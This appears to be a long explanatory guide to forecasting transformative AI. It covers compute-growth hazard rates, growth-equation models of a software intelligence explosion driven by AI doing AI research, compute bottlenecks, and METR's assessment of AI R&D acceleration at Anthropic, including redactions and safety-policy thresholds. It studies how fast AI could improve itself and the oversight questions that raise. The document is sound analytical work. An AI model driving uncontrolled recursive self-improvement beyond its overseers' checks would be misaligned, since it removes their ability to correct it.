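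She gives the event a 28% chance of happening by the end of 2030 if computing grows fivefold each year until then. Her probabilities for later years depend on what happens after 2030.

| Growth of computing after 2030 | Hazard rate in 2030 | Hazard rate in 2031 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times a year | 9% | 10% | 2034 |
| 2.5 times a year | 9% | 6% | 2036 |
| 1.3 times a year | 9% | 2% | 2050 |

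Her belief about what AI needs is the same in every row. The bottom row has a 28% chance within four years but a median 24 years away. If growth slows and 2030 passes without the event, her remaining probability is spread over decades, so she should move her date back by much more than the time that has passed.

Cotra's 2022 forecast has the same shape but with a later slowdown. Her probabilities imply a hazard rate of about 4% a year from 2030 to 2036, 6% from 2036 to 2040, and 2% in the 2040s.

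The drop would be less sudden in practice, because nobody knows which year the slowdown will come, and averaging over the possible years spreads the drop out. The AI Futures forecasters and Epoch AI expect the slowdown within a few years, while a commenter on Sharmake's repost of Erdil's essay gave a range of 2027 to 2033. Better algorithms would also make the drop smaller. If they keep improving threefold a year whatever happens to computing, the growth of effective compute, measured in factors of ten, falls by half instead of by five-sixths.

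### Erdil's case for later dates

Erdil begins by asking which trend shows that AI will automate all remote work in two or three years. No benchmark measures this directly, and labour's share of the US economy would suggest a century or more. He thinks the revenue of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, is the best available trend, and extrapolates it as follows:

1. Jobs that people can do from home pay about $7.4 trillion a year in the United States.
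2. Scaling up to the world gives about $30 trillion, or $20 trillion after allowing for fewer such jobs elsewhere.
3. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its average exponential rate, it would reach $20 trillion in seven or eight years.
4. Since early 2023, however, the revenue had grown by a roughly constant amount each quarter. At that pace it would take centuries.

Erdil expects something in between, with the growth rate falling by about 30% for each doubling. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but has doubled at most twice since 2000, after adjusting for inflation.

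He says that allowing for any slowdown puts the date decades away, but this seems too strong. Going from $100 billion to $20 trillion takes 7.6 doublings. If the first takes a year and growth slows by 30% with each doubling, the total is over 30 years, but if it slows by 15%, the total is 14 years. A commenter under Sharmake's repost made a more basic objection, that Nvidia's revenue measures what companies put into AI and is a poor measure of how much work AI has taken over. The trend could therefore be misleading in either direction.

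Later figures don't show which curve is right, because the two are still close. Epoch AI says growth in Nvidia's AI sales steadied at about 70% a year after 2023. Starting from $100 billion, that rate gives $289 billion after two years, while Erdil's constant increase gives $260 billion.

His second argument uses Moravec's paradox, which is that many tasks that are easy for people are hard for machines. Brains had a very long time to evolve efficient ways of handling everyday perception and action, but almost none to evolve efficient arithmetic. So computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at tasks that involve acting over many steps. Erdil expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI takes on more ordinary work. An AI workforce would then need at least as much computing as the brains it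 replaces.

Erdil estimates that each human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, which makes about 8 × 10²⁴ for everyone alive. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together could perform 4 × 10²¹, about one two-thousandth of that. He calculates that in 20 years, $10 trillion a year would buy around ten times the computing power of all human brains. If the chips' combined computing power kept growing at its recent rate of 2.5 times a year, it would match that of all human brains by early 2033. But if that growth requires spending to rise by 70% a year, spending would pass Erdil's $10 trillion by 2031. His date therefore depends largely on how much he thinks people will pay for AI before it has transformed the economy.

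Erdil supported his pessimism about efficiency with revenue figures. In April 2025 the AI industry earned only about $10,000 a year for each chip equivalent to Nvidia's H100, roughly what the world economy produces per person. This figure had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, and he saw no reason to expect a large increase soon. Anthropic's results in 2026 are evidence against his view, though one company's growth spurt may not last. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's yearly revenue rate went from about $9 billion to over $47 billion in five months. Outside forecasters expect its data-centre power to grow about fourfold over the whole of 2026, so its revenue per chip has probably more than doubled.

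He had moved his date earlier by the time he wrote the essay. In a November 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, he put AI that can do any remote job about 40 years away. He later said he had underestimated how quickly AI would improve at mathematics and AI companies' revenue would grow.

Erdil's probabilities of 30% within ten years and 50% within 20 imply a hazard rate of about 3.5% a year in the first decade and 3.3% in the second. The rate hardly falls because he expects AI to speed up the economy gradually, as it automates more kinds of work, and a larger economy to pay for more computing. He puts little weight on an earlier burst of progress in software alone. He argues that automating a researcher's job may be almost as hard as automating remote work in general, and that researchers also need computing and data. Many improvements also work only in very large models, so researchers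 can't find them with small experiments. He calls these arguments "not very strong" and gives about a 10% chance that algorithmic progress will speed up tenfold for at least a few months in the next decade while computing no more than doubles.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds a good chance that a shortage of computing wouldn't prevent such an explosion. If so, the hazard rate could stay high after growth in the supply of chips slows, provided AI is good enough at research by then.

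## Work out whether AI research done by AI would keep accelerating

If growth in the supply of chips slows, AI could still improve quickly through better software, and AI systems might do the research that produces it. A company can put an improved model to work on the next improvement almost at once, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build. Chan, Winter and colleagues think this loop could compress years of progress into months (*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, 2026). The group of more than 20 includes Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

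Better software gives the company more research labour, because the same chips can run more copies of an AI, or a more capable one. But people tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more research than the last. Economists can weigh these opposing effects with an equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth.

### The growth equation and the returns ratio r

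The equation for software progress is

rate of improvement = *c* × *A*^(1 − *β*) × *E*^*λ*

where *c* is a constant and

- ***A*** is the quality of the software, usually measured by how little computing it needs for a given result.
- ***E*** is research effort, such as the number of researchers.
- ***λ*** describes how much extra researchers help. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is below 1, they partly duplicate each other's work.
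- ***β*** describes how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose AI does all the research and the company's stock of chips stays the same. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *E* is proportional to *A*. The rest is substitution:

1. Replacing *E* with *A* turns the equation into rate of improvement = *c* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*), with a new constant.
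2. Dividing by *A* gives the growth rate, *c* × *A*^(*λ* − *β*).
3. Each doubling of *A* therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^(*λ* − *β*).

Growth gets faster with each doubling if the returns ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is above 1, continues at a constant rate if *r* is exactly 1, and slows if *r* is below 1.

Ord also uses the letter *r*, but for the whole exponent in step 1. His *r* equals 1 + *λ* − *β*. Both versions cross 1 at the same point, but they measure different things. If *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.3, the returns ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.3. (With the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, both happen to be about 1.39, so a reader could easily miss the difference.)

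### Three values of r

Chan and colleagues use *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which are averages of estimates for three areas of AI research. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, an estimate of how long better software has recently taken to halve the computing needed to train a model of a given ability. Each doubling then takes 2^(−0.39), or 76%, as long as the one before. The doublings take 4.5 months, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19 months.

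The table compares this with two other values of *r*, keeping *β* and the first doubling the same.

| Improvement in software | *r* = 1.39 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold (3 doublings) | 11 months | 14 months | 17 months |
| 64-fold (6 doublings) | 15 months | 2.3 years | 4 years |
| 4,096-fold (12 doublings) | 18 months | 4.5 years | 18 years |
| Million-fold (20 doublings) | 19 months | 7.5 years | 105 years |
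| Infinity | 19 months | never | never |

The same loop can therefore produce either an explosion within two years or decades of slowing progress. With *r* at 0.7, each doubling takes 23% longer than the last, and only about 12 fit into 20 years. The value of *r* matters much less for events that need little further improvement. If a forecaster thinks an event needs only an eightfold improvement in software once AI has taken over the research, *r* changes the date by about six months. If the event needs a 4,096-fold improvement, whether the forecast is near-term or long-run depends on *r*.

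Chan and colleagues' main result is that after about 17 months, software would be improving ten times as fast as today, so a year's worth of software progress would take five weeks. But Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software has produced only about half of recent AI progress, and additional computing the other half. If so, and the supply of computing stops growing, AI as a whole would improve more slowly than it does today until software progress had doubled its pace, which would take nine and a half months with *r* at 1.39. Once software was improving ten times as fast as today, AI as a whole would be improving five times as fast, and a year's worth of AI progress would take ten weeks.

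Even when *r* is below 1, software in the same equation eventually settles into steady exponential growth if the company keeps adding chips to run its AI researchers. Its doubling time is then that of the chips multiplied by (1 − *r*)/*r*. For example, if *r* is 0.7 and computing grows by 30% a year, computing doubles every 32 months and software would end up doubling every 14 months, about a third as fast as it does now.

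### Why r doesn't fix the date by itself

Two loops with the same *r* can run at very different speeds, because the change in growth rate depends on *λ* − *β*, not on their ratio. The *λ* of 1.40 is suspiciously high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists usually assume at most twice as fast. If we keep *r* at 1.39 but lower *λ* to 1, the infinity comes after 26 months instead of 19, and if we lower *λ* to 0.5, it comes after 49 months.

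The 19-month figure is also based on the assumption that research starts at today's pace when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues' own estimate of the AI workforce makes this doubtful. They divide the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI could generate each day by the 500,000 or so that an AI used on research tasks of up to eight hours. If expert-level AI costs about as much to run as current models, that gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million.

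A company that now has 2,000 researchers would get at least a thousand times as many. With *λ* at 1.40, the equation then makes progress 16,000 times as fast, and software doubles every 12 minutes. This isn't credible, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish. The equation doesn't limit how much work can happen at once, and economists developed it for economies where the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year. Starting at today's pace avoids the absurd result, but the 19 months then leave out whatever initial jump a large AI workforce would produce.

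### How researchers estimate r

No company has fully automated its AI research, so the estimates of *r* come from research done by people. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) compares the growth of research effort with the growth of software efficiency. If efficiency doubles each time effort doubles, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples, *r* is 2. This calculation follows from the equation when software improves at a steady rate, because rising effort then exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

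Chan and colleagues' first method measures research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models by the number of published papers. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

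These intervals cover very different futures. If *β* and the 4.5 months stay the same, software becomes infinitely good after about eight months at the top of the first interval, but doubles 13 times in 20 years at the bottom.

Ho and Whitfill's second method measures effort at OpenAI after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. Computing grew about 3.7 times a year and staff about 2.3 times. They guess that computing takes up two-thirds of research spending and weight it accordingly, which puts growth in total effort at about 3.2 times a year. Software efficiency grew about 3 times a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by that of effort growth (1.10 / 1.15) gives an *r* of about 0.96. For language models, counting a company's resources instead of papers therefore moves the central estimate from well above the threshold to just below it.

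Both methods miss some of the research that mattered. Many language models use "residual connections", which pass information past a layer of the network. Computer vision research contributed a lot to this idea, but a count of language papers excludes that research. OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the academics whose ideas the company uses. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI did, so including it would lower the growth rate of total effort and raise *r*.

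Chan and colleagues suggest that the estimates of *r* may instead be too high. Software and computing improved together, and some software improvements only help much in very large models. The estimates may therefore credit software with gains that also needed more computing. If so, *r* would be lower once the supply of chips stopped growing.

Another problem is what *A* measures. The step from *A* to *E* is straightforward if *A* is the efficiency of running an AI, because twice the efficiency means twice as many copies. But the estimates of *r* use the efficiency of training, and improving that gives a company a more capable AI instead of more copies of the old one. Nobody knows how many average researchers one brilliant researcher is worth. If no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius, a more capable AI would add more effort than the equation assumes, and the loop would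 be stronger. Ord similarly says that most of these models describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has yet properly modelled an explosion in intelligence.

The estimates make an *r* above 1 quite plausible, and perhaps more likely than not for language models if we leave computing aside, but they are too uncertain to support a date. A forecaster who relies on *r* = 1.39 should also give substantial probability to values below 1.

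### Computing for experiments

The need for computing power to run experiments may be the strongest reason to expect the loop to slow down. Ho and Whitfill consider a case where research effort depends on both computing and labour, with two-thirds of the weight on computing. If the number of AI researchers doubles but the company has no more chips for experiments, effective effort rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), or only 26%. This weighting divides *r* by three, so their central estimates fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6, and only the very top of the interval for language models stays above 1. If we also divide the 1.39 from the worked example by three, software doubles eight or nine times in 20 years.

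The calculation assumes that labour can always make up for some of the missing computing. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one can replace the other. If *σ* is above 1, enough labour can make up for almost any shortage of computing. If it is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits total output, and if it is 0, extra labour is useless without extra computing.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate *σ* for leading AI companies, and their two versions of the model disagree completely:

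- In the first version, research combines labour with the company's total research computing. Here they find that the two are strong substitutes, so the loop could accelerate without more chips.
- The second version allows for experiments getting larger as the leading models do. Here they find that *σ* is about 0, so the loop would stall.

Suppose a company's research computing and its largest training run both grow tenfold. By the first measure, its researchers have ten times as much computing, but by the second they have gained nothing, because they can run no more full-scale experiments than before. Both versions of the estimate are also rough, because they rely on computing and wage data constructed from limited information.

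A bottleneck can still leave room for a great deal of acceleration. Forethought gives an example in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That figure corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.83 if computing and labour have equal weights. With the same weights, a *σ* of 0.67 limits the speedup to 4 times, and a *σ* of 0.5 limits it to 2. A speedup of 30 would mean a year's software progress in 12 days, while a speedup of 2 would barely make up for the loss of growth in computing. So a *σ* below 1 doesn't by itself rule out an explosion in practice.

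One reply to the objection is that the amount of computing per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude over the history of AI, and neither computing nor researchers has become a hard limit. This is a good argument against a bottleneck in total computing, but a much weaker one against a bottleneck in full-scale experiments, because the number a company can afford has changed far less.

Another reply, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, is that better algorithms also make experiments and training runs more efficient, so a company could keep running more of them on the same chips. Chan and colleagues explain why this may not help. Suppose a new algorithm does the same work with a tenth of the computing. An experiment on last year's model will then need a tenth as many chips, but the company will also use the algorithm to train a much better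 model on all its chips, and an experiment on that model will take as many chips as before.

The disagreement is therefore over whether researchers can tell from small experiments what will work in large models. They already extrapolate some results from very small training runs, and AI might learn to do this better. But Josephson argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, much as Erdil does, that the algorithms that help most at large scale also need the most computing to find and test.

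That pattern could result partly from companies expecting more chips every year, which gave them little reason to look for algorithms that make the best use of a fixed number. If their computing stopped growing, they might look for such algorithms, as academic researchers with small budgets do now. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that give randomly chosen research teams different amounts of computing, which would provide better evidence than any of these arguments.

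A shortage of training data may hold AI back less in AI research than in other fields. Chan and colleagues point out that AI agents can quickly test a software change and learn from the result, whereas a test in biology may require a slow laboratory experiment.

### A minimum time for each round

The growth equation assumes that every small improvement immediately helps to produce the next. In reality, somebody has to design, train and test a new AI before it can do any research. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time, and proves that there can be no mathematical singularity if it has a minimum above zero:

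1. Each round improves the AI by a finite amount, however large.
2. If no round can be shorter than, say, a week, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date.
3. A finite number of finite improvements adds up to a finite total.

Progress can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into that time. Adding the same amount of improvement each round is then enough. If the rounds don't shorten that quickly, progress stays finite at any given time, however quickly the improvement per round grows.

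This result doesn't rule out extremely fast growth. Suppose an AI has a capability of 10 on some scale, and each round increases its capability by the square of its current value. Its capability reaches 110 after one round, then 12,210, then about 149 million, then about 22 quadrillion. If each round takes three months, these four rounds take a year. Growth is super-exponential throughout, but capability remains finite after any number of rounds. If the improvements fed back continuously, as in the growth equation, the same rule would reach infinity in about nine days.

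We can add a generation time to the worked example with *r* = 1.39. The table assumes research effort stays at the level set by the last finished AI until the next one is ready.

| Time since full automation | No delay | Three-month rounds | Six-month rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 13-fold | 5-fold | 4-fold |
| 18 months | 1,900-fold | 18-fold | 9-fold |
| 24 months | (infinite at 19 months) | 107-fold | 24-fold |
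| 36 months | | 290,000-fold | 520-fold |

A three-month round removes the infinity but delays a thousandfold improvement by only about a year, which wouldn't turn a near-term forecast into a long-run one. Li and colleagues also prove that any fixed delay prevents the infinity in a version of this equation, and that growth remains faster than exponential if *r* is above 1.

Three months is a realistic figure for a large training run today, but companies can also improve a finished model more quickly by training it further. More efficient code can speed up an AI that is already running. The loops Ord lists take anywhere from seconds, for an AI that rewrites the software tools around it, to decades, for a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else about the AI changes.

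Ord thinks a likely course is that progress speeds up while AI takes over more of the work and shortens each round. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a constant but much faster exponential rate, then level off. He warns that even a constant speedup could be dangerous, because if research ran ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of AI progress every year.

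### How much room software has to improve

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so *r* must eventually fall below 1. It matters for a forecast whether this happens before or after the event. In the worked example with *r* = 1.39 and no delay, suppose software can improve only eightfold before it reaches its limit. Progress at that point is a little more than twice as fast as at the start, and people outside the company might hardly notice an acceleration. If software can instead improve a thousandfold, progress becomes 15 times as fast by the time it reaches the limit.

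Nobody knows where the limit is, and different parts of the software will have different limits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of low-level code that uses 50% of a chip's theoretical capacity, which AI can make at most twice as efficient. A similar limit applies when AI can improve only some of the steps in a process. If a company uses half its computing on each of two steps and AI eliminates the computing needed for one, efficiency doubles and then stops rising until the other step improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect such growth spurts because AI is better at some parts of the research than at others.

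There is some early evidence of AI running out of improvements. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply than people did, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding more, at about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. Since the software evidently still had room for improvement, the test is mainly evidence of the limits of the agents METR used, and only weak evidence of the limits of software. Better agents might get further.

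A limit on AI's ability could matter more than a limit on its efficiency. Ord points out that even unlimited computing power might not make an AI good at work that no program can score.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. While people still do part of it, the loop is weaker, because extra copies of an AI can't help with tasks that only people can do. In the simplest case, if people do a tenth of the work and AI finishes the rest instantly, research runs at most ten times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency gives the company more AI labour for tasks that AI can already do, whereas greater capability reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. Because every task is needed, efficiency gains help less and less unless capability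 improves too.

Cunningham and colleagues ask when an incomplete loop would become strong enough to keep AI accelerating with no growth in staff or computing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration, and their rough calculation goes as follows:

1. In the years their data cover, research effort and the efficiency of algorithms both grew about threefold a year. So effort has to triple each time efficiency triples, or progress slows down.
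2. A threefold gain in efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 7 points.
3. The loop can sustain itself if those 7 points are enough to triple research effort. That is about 15% more effort for each point.
4. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, the score rose 16 points. Anthropic's engineers said that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI gave them no help at the start, this comes to 9% per point.

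At 9% per point, a threefold gain in efficiency would not quite double research effort. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain an acceleration, even using the engineers' fourfold figure, which is probably too high. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive.

Different inputs can reverse this conclusion. The 9% is an average over more than a year. If the whole fourfold gain came in the second half of the 16 points, the recent figure would be 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate that the efficiency of algorithms improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that estimate and the same growth in effort, the threshold drops to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. But research effort has probably grown faster since companies began using coding agents heavily,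 which would raise the threshold.

In a note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that the loop is below the threshold but newer systems are probably getting close to it. The number that most needs better measurement is how much AI actually speeds up work inside the companies.

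By these figures, a 1% improvement in algorithms now leads to about 0.6% more research effort. Under full automation it would lead to 1% more, as in the growth equation, and the condition for acceleration would again be that *r* is above 1. So automating the remaining tasks can strengthen the loop by less than a factor of two, unless more capable AI contributes more to research than a larger number of copies would. If *r* is well below 1, for instance because experiments need more computing, even full automation won't make progress accelerate on its own.

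Crossing the threshold wouldn't prove that acceleration will continue either. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can't establish whether growth will reach a mathematical singularity, because that depends on how the loop behaves at every later level. A strong loop today is evidence for continued acceleration, but the loop could weaken as soon as AI has made the easy improvements.

### Loops that run through several technologies

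A software loop too weak to keep accelerating by itself could still do so with help from other technologies. Better AI can design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek analyse such networks of technologies in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Cunningham and colleagues set out the paper's main condition for explosive growth.

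The first step is to write down how strongly each technology speeds up its own progress and that of the others. Take software and chips, and suppose a 1% improvement in either one raises its own rate of improvement by 0.7%. Each falls 0.3 short of the 1% it would need to keep growing at a constant rate, so each would slow down if left alone. Now suppose a 1% improvement in either one also raises the other's rate of improvement by 0.4%. The pair accelerates if the product of the two cross effects is larger than the product of the two shortfalls. Here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so it does. (In general, the condition is that the largest eigenvalue of the table of effects exceeds 1. In this example it is 1.1.)

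According to Chan and colleagues, the working paper also finds that fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle lead to an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. If so, an *r* below 1 for software doesn't prove that AI progress must slow down. Revenue can create a similar feedback loop, since better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips.

These wider loops are slower than the software loop, because designing a chip, building a factory and filling a data centre takes years. The condition determines whether progress would accelerate, but not when. If software alone has an *r* of 0.7 and each round through chips takes three years, progress would slow for the first few years after AI took over the research and speed up only once the new chips arrived in large numbers. A forecaster who relies on this route has a good argument for an acceleration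 in the 2030s or 2040s, but a much weaker one for 2028.

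## Check whether AI is already speeding up AI research

Whether AI research can keep accelerating depends partly on how much AI speeds it up today. AI companies publish many figures that seem to answer this, but the figures measure at least four different things:

1. **The share of code that AI writes.** In 2026 Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote over 80% of the code that the company added to its software, according to company figures that Tom's Hardware describes as self-reported and unaudited.
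2. **A researcher's productivity.** Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a strict definition. A fourfold gain means the company would be equally happy to have no AI at all if its technical staff could do four hours of work in every hour.
3. **The speed of research.** This is how quickly the company finds better algorithms and training methods.
4. **The speed of overall AI progress.** This is how quickly the models improve, whether from research or from more computing.

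Doubling the first doesn't necessarily change the fourth much. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. AI writes 40% of her code, and she spends 12 hours a week writing the other 60% by hand.

1. AI's share doubles to 80%. She now writes a third as much code by hand, which takes her 4 hours instead of 12. Even if checking the extra AI code takes no time, her week's work still takes 32 hours, so she is 1.25 times as productive.
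2. Research also needs computing for experiments. If labour has a third of the weight in research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guessed, research goes 1.25^(1/3), or 1.08, times as fast.
3. If software accounts for half of AI progress and growth in computing for the other half, AI progress as a whole goes 1.04 times as fast.

The table applies the last two steps to larger gains in productivity. The final column uses a weight of one half for labour in research instead of a third.

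| Researcher's productivity | Speed of research | Speed of AI progress | Speed of AI progress if labour has half the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.06 |
| 2 times | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| 4 times | 1.59 | 1.29 | 1.50 |
| 12 times | 2.29 | 1.64 | 2.23 |

The weights are guesses, and the calculation could understate AI's effect because it leaves out the chance that AI makes experiments need less computing power, which would let researchers run more of them on the same chips. Still, a company whose staff are twice as productive could easily be improving its models only 10 or 20% faster.

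### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tried to measure the fourth quantity directly. On 5 November 2026 it published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and internal surveys. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

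METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the team was not unanimous. The team also relied on evidence that the public can't see.

The public part of the evidence is mainly the 1.9-fold speedup in Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees, so it could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

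The 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 allows only for uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the drop could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration is an artefact.

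For October 2026, METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, with a lot of uncertainty. For late 2025, it thought other causes had probably played a large role. It was confident that Anthropic hadn't simply begun to expand its computing power for training faster. One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try many more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Brinsa adds that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speedup came from AI.

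Most of this was AI helping people. METR reported that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop the loop, such as a shortage of computing power for experiments, and saw no evidence of a serious one in the next 12 months. But it wasn't confident about this, because its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more, according to passages Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

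### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that a redaction mattered but not what was behind it. Bot Mutiny lists the main things that METR saw and couldn't describe:

- key intermediate measures
- estimates of algorithmic progress
- details of bottlenecks and forecasts

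Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR disclosed that a team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks.

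Outsiders can therefore partly check the benchmark estimate, but they have to trust METR about the 80%. That is a serious weakness, because the 80% determines whether the study is evidence of a feedback loop or only of a company doing well. It is also unclear from Anthropic's motives which direction any bias would take. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which could have given it a reason to advertise fast progress, but its chief executive had just called for the industry to slow down.

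### The factor of two in Anthropic's own reports

In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more. METR's November figure of "around twice" may not contradict the August report, because the two figures may measure different things.

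METR's factor of two includes every cause, not only AI. If the historical pace is 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the pace without AI would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2, or about 1.7, times as fast. If Anthropic meant the pace at which its models improve, there is no conflict, because 1.7 is below its factor of two. If it meant research alone, there is a conflict when half of AI progress comes from computing that grows at its old rate, because research then has to go 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to go 1.7 times as fast.

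Anthropic was less sure of the August figure in private. Brinsa describes a non-public version of the report whose central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration might plausibly have passed two. Using the same document, METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR said the public report understated the acceleration overall.

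The exact figure matters to Anthropic because its safety policy attaches consequences to a dramatic acceleration. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought these models might plausibly have crossed their early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra went further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes. Based on her reading of METR's study and the policy, she thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

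### Why staff polls and lines of code overstate the gain

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains than METR found. According to Todd, they reported a median of 2x for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and an average of 4x for Mythos Preview. The Indian Express reports that by October the average was about 12x for the best internal model, twice the figure for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Staff gave the October answers by adding emoji reactions to a Slack message, and METR treated them as very weak evidence.

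We have other reasons to distrust such answers. In an earlier randomized trial by METR, experienced open-source developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Early-2025 models slowed them down, although they thought AI was helping. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February Risk Report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

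A better trial might settle the matter, but such trials have become harder to run. In METR's follow-up, newer models did speed developers up, but METR (2026) calls the method unreliable because some developers refused to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study. One developer told METR they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. When people leave out the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial underestimates the speedup. Self-reports are probably too high and the trial's results too low, and the true gain could be far from both.

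The answers also depend on what people are asked. In a survey of AI use, METR (2026) found that participants typically thought AI made them 3 times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Asked the same question about each year, participants said AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times in March 2027. This growth is steady and shows no sign of the sixfold rise that Anthropic's polls suggest for eight months of 2026, though Anthropic's staff have better models than most people.

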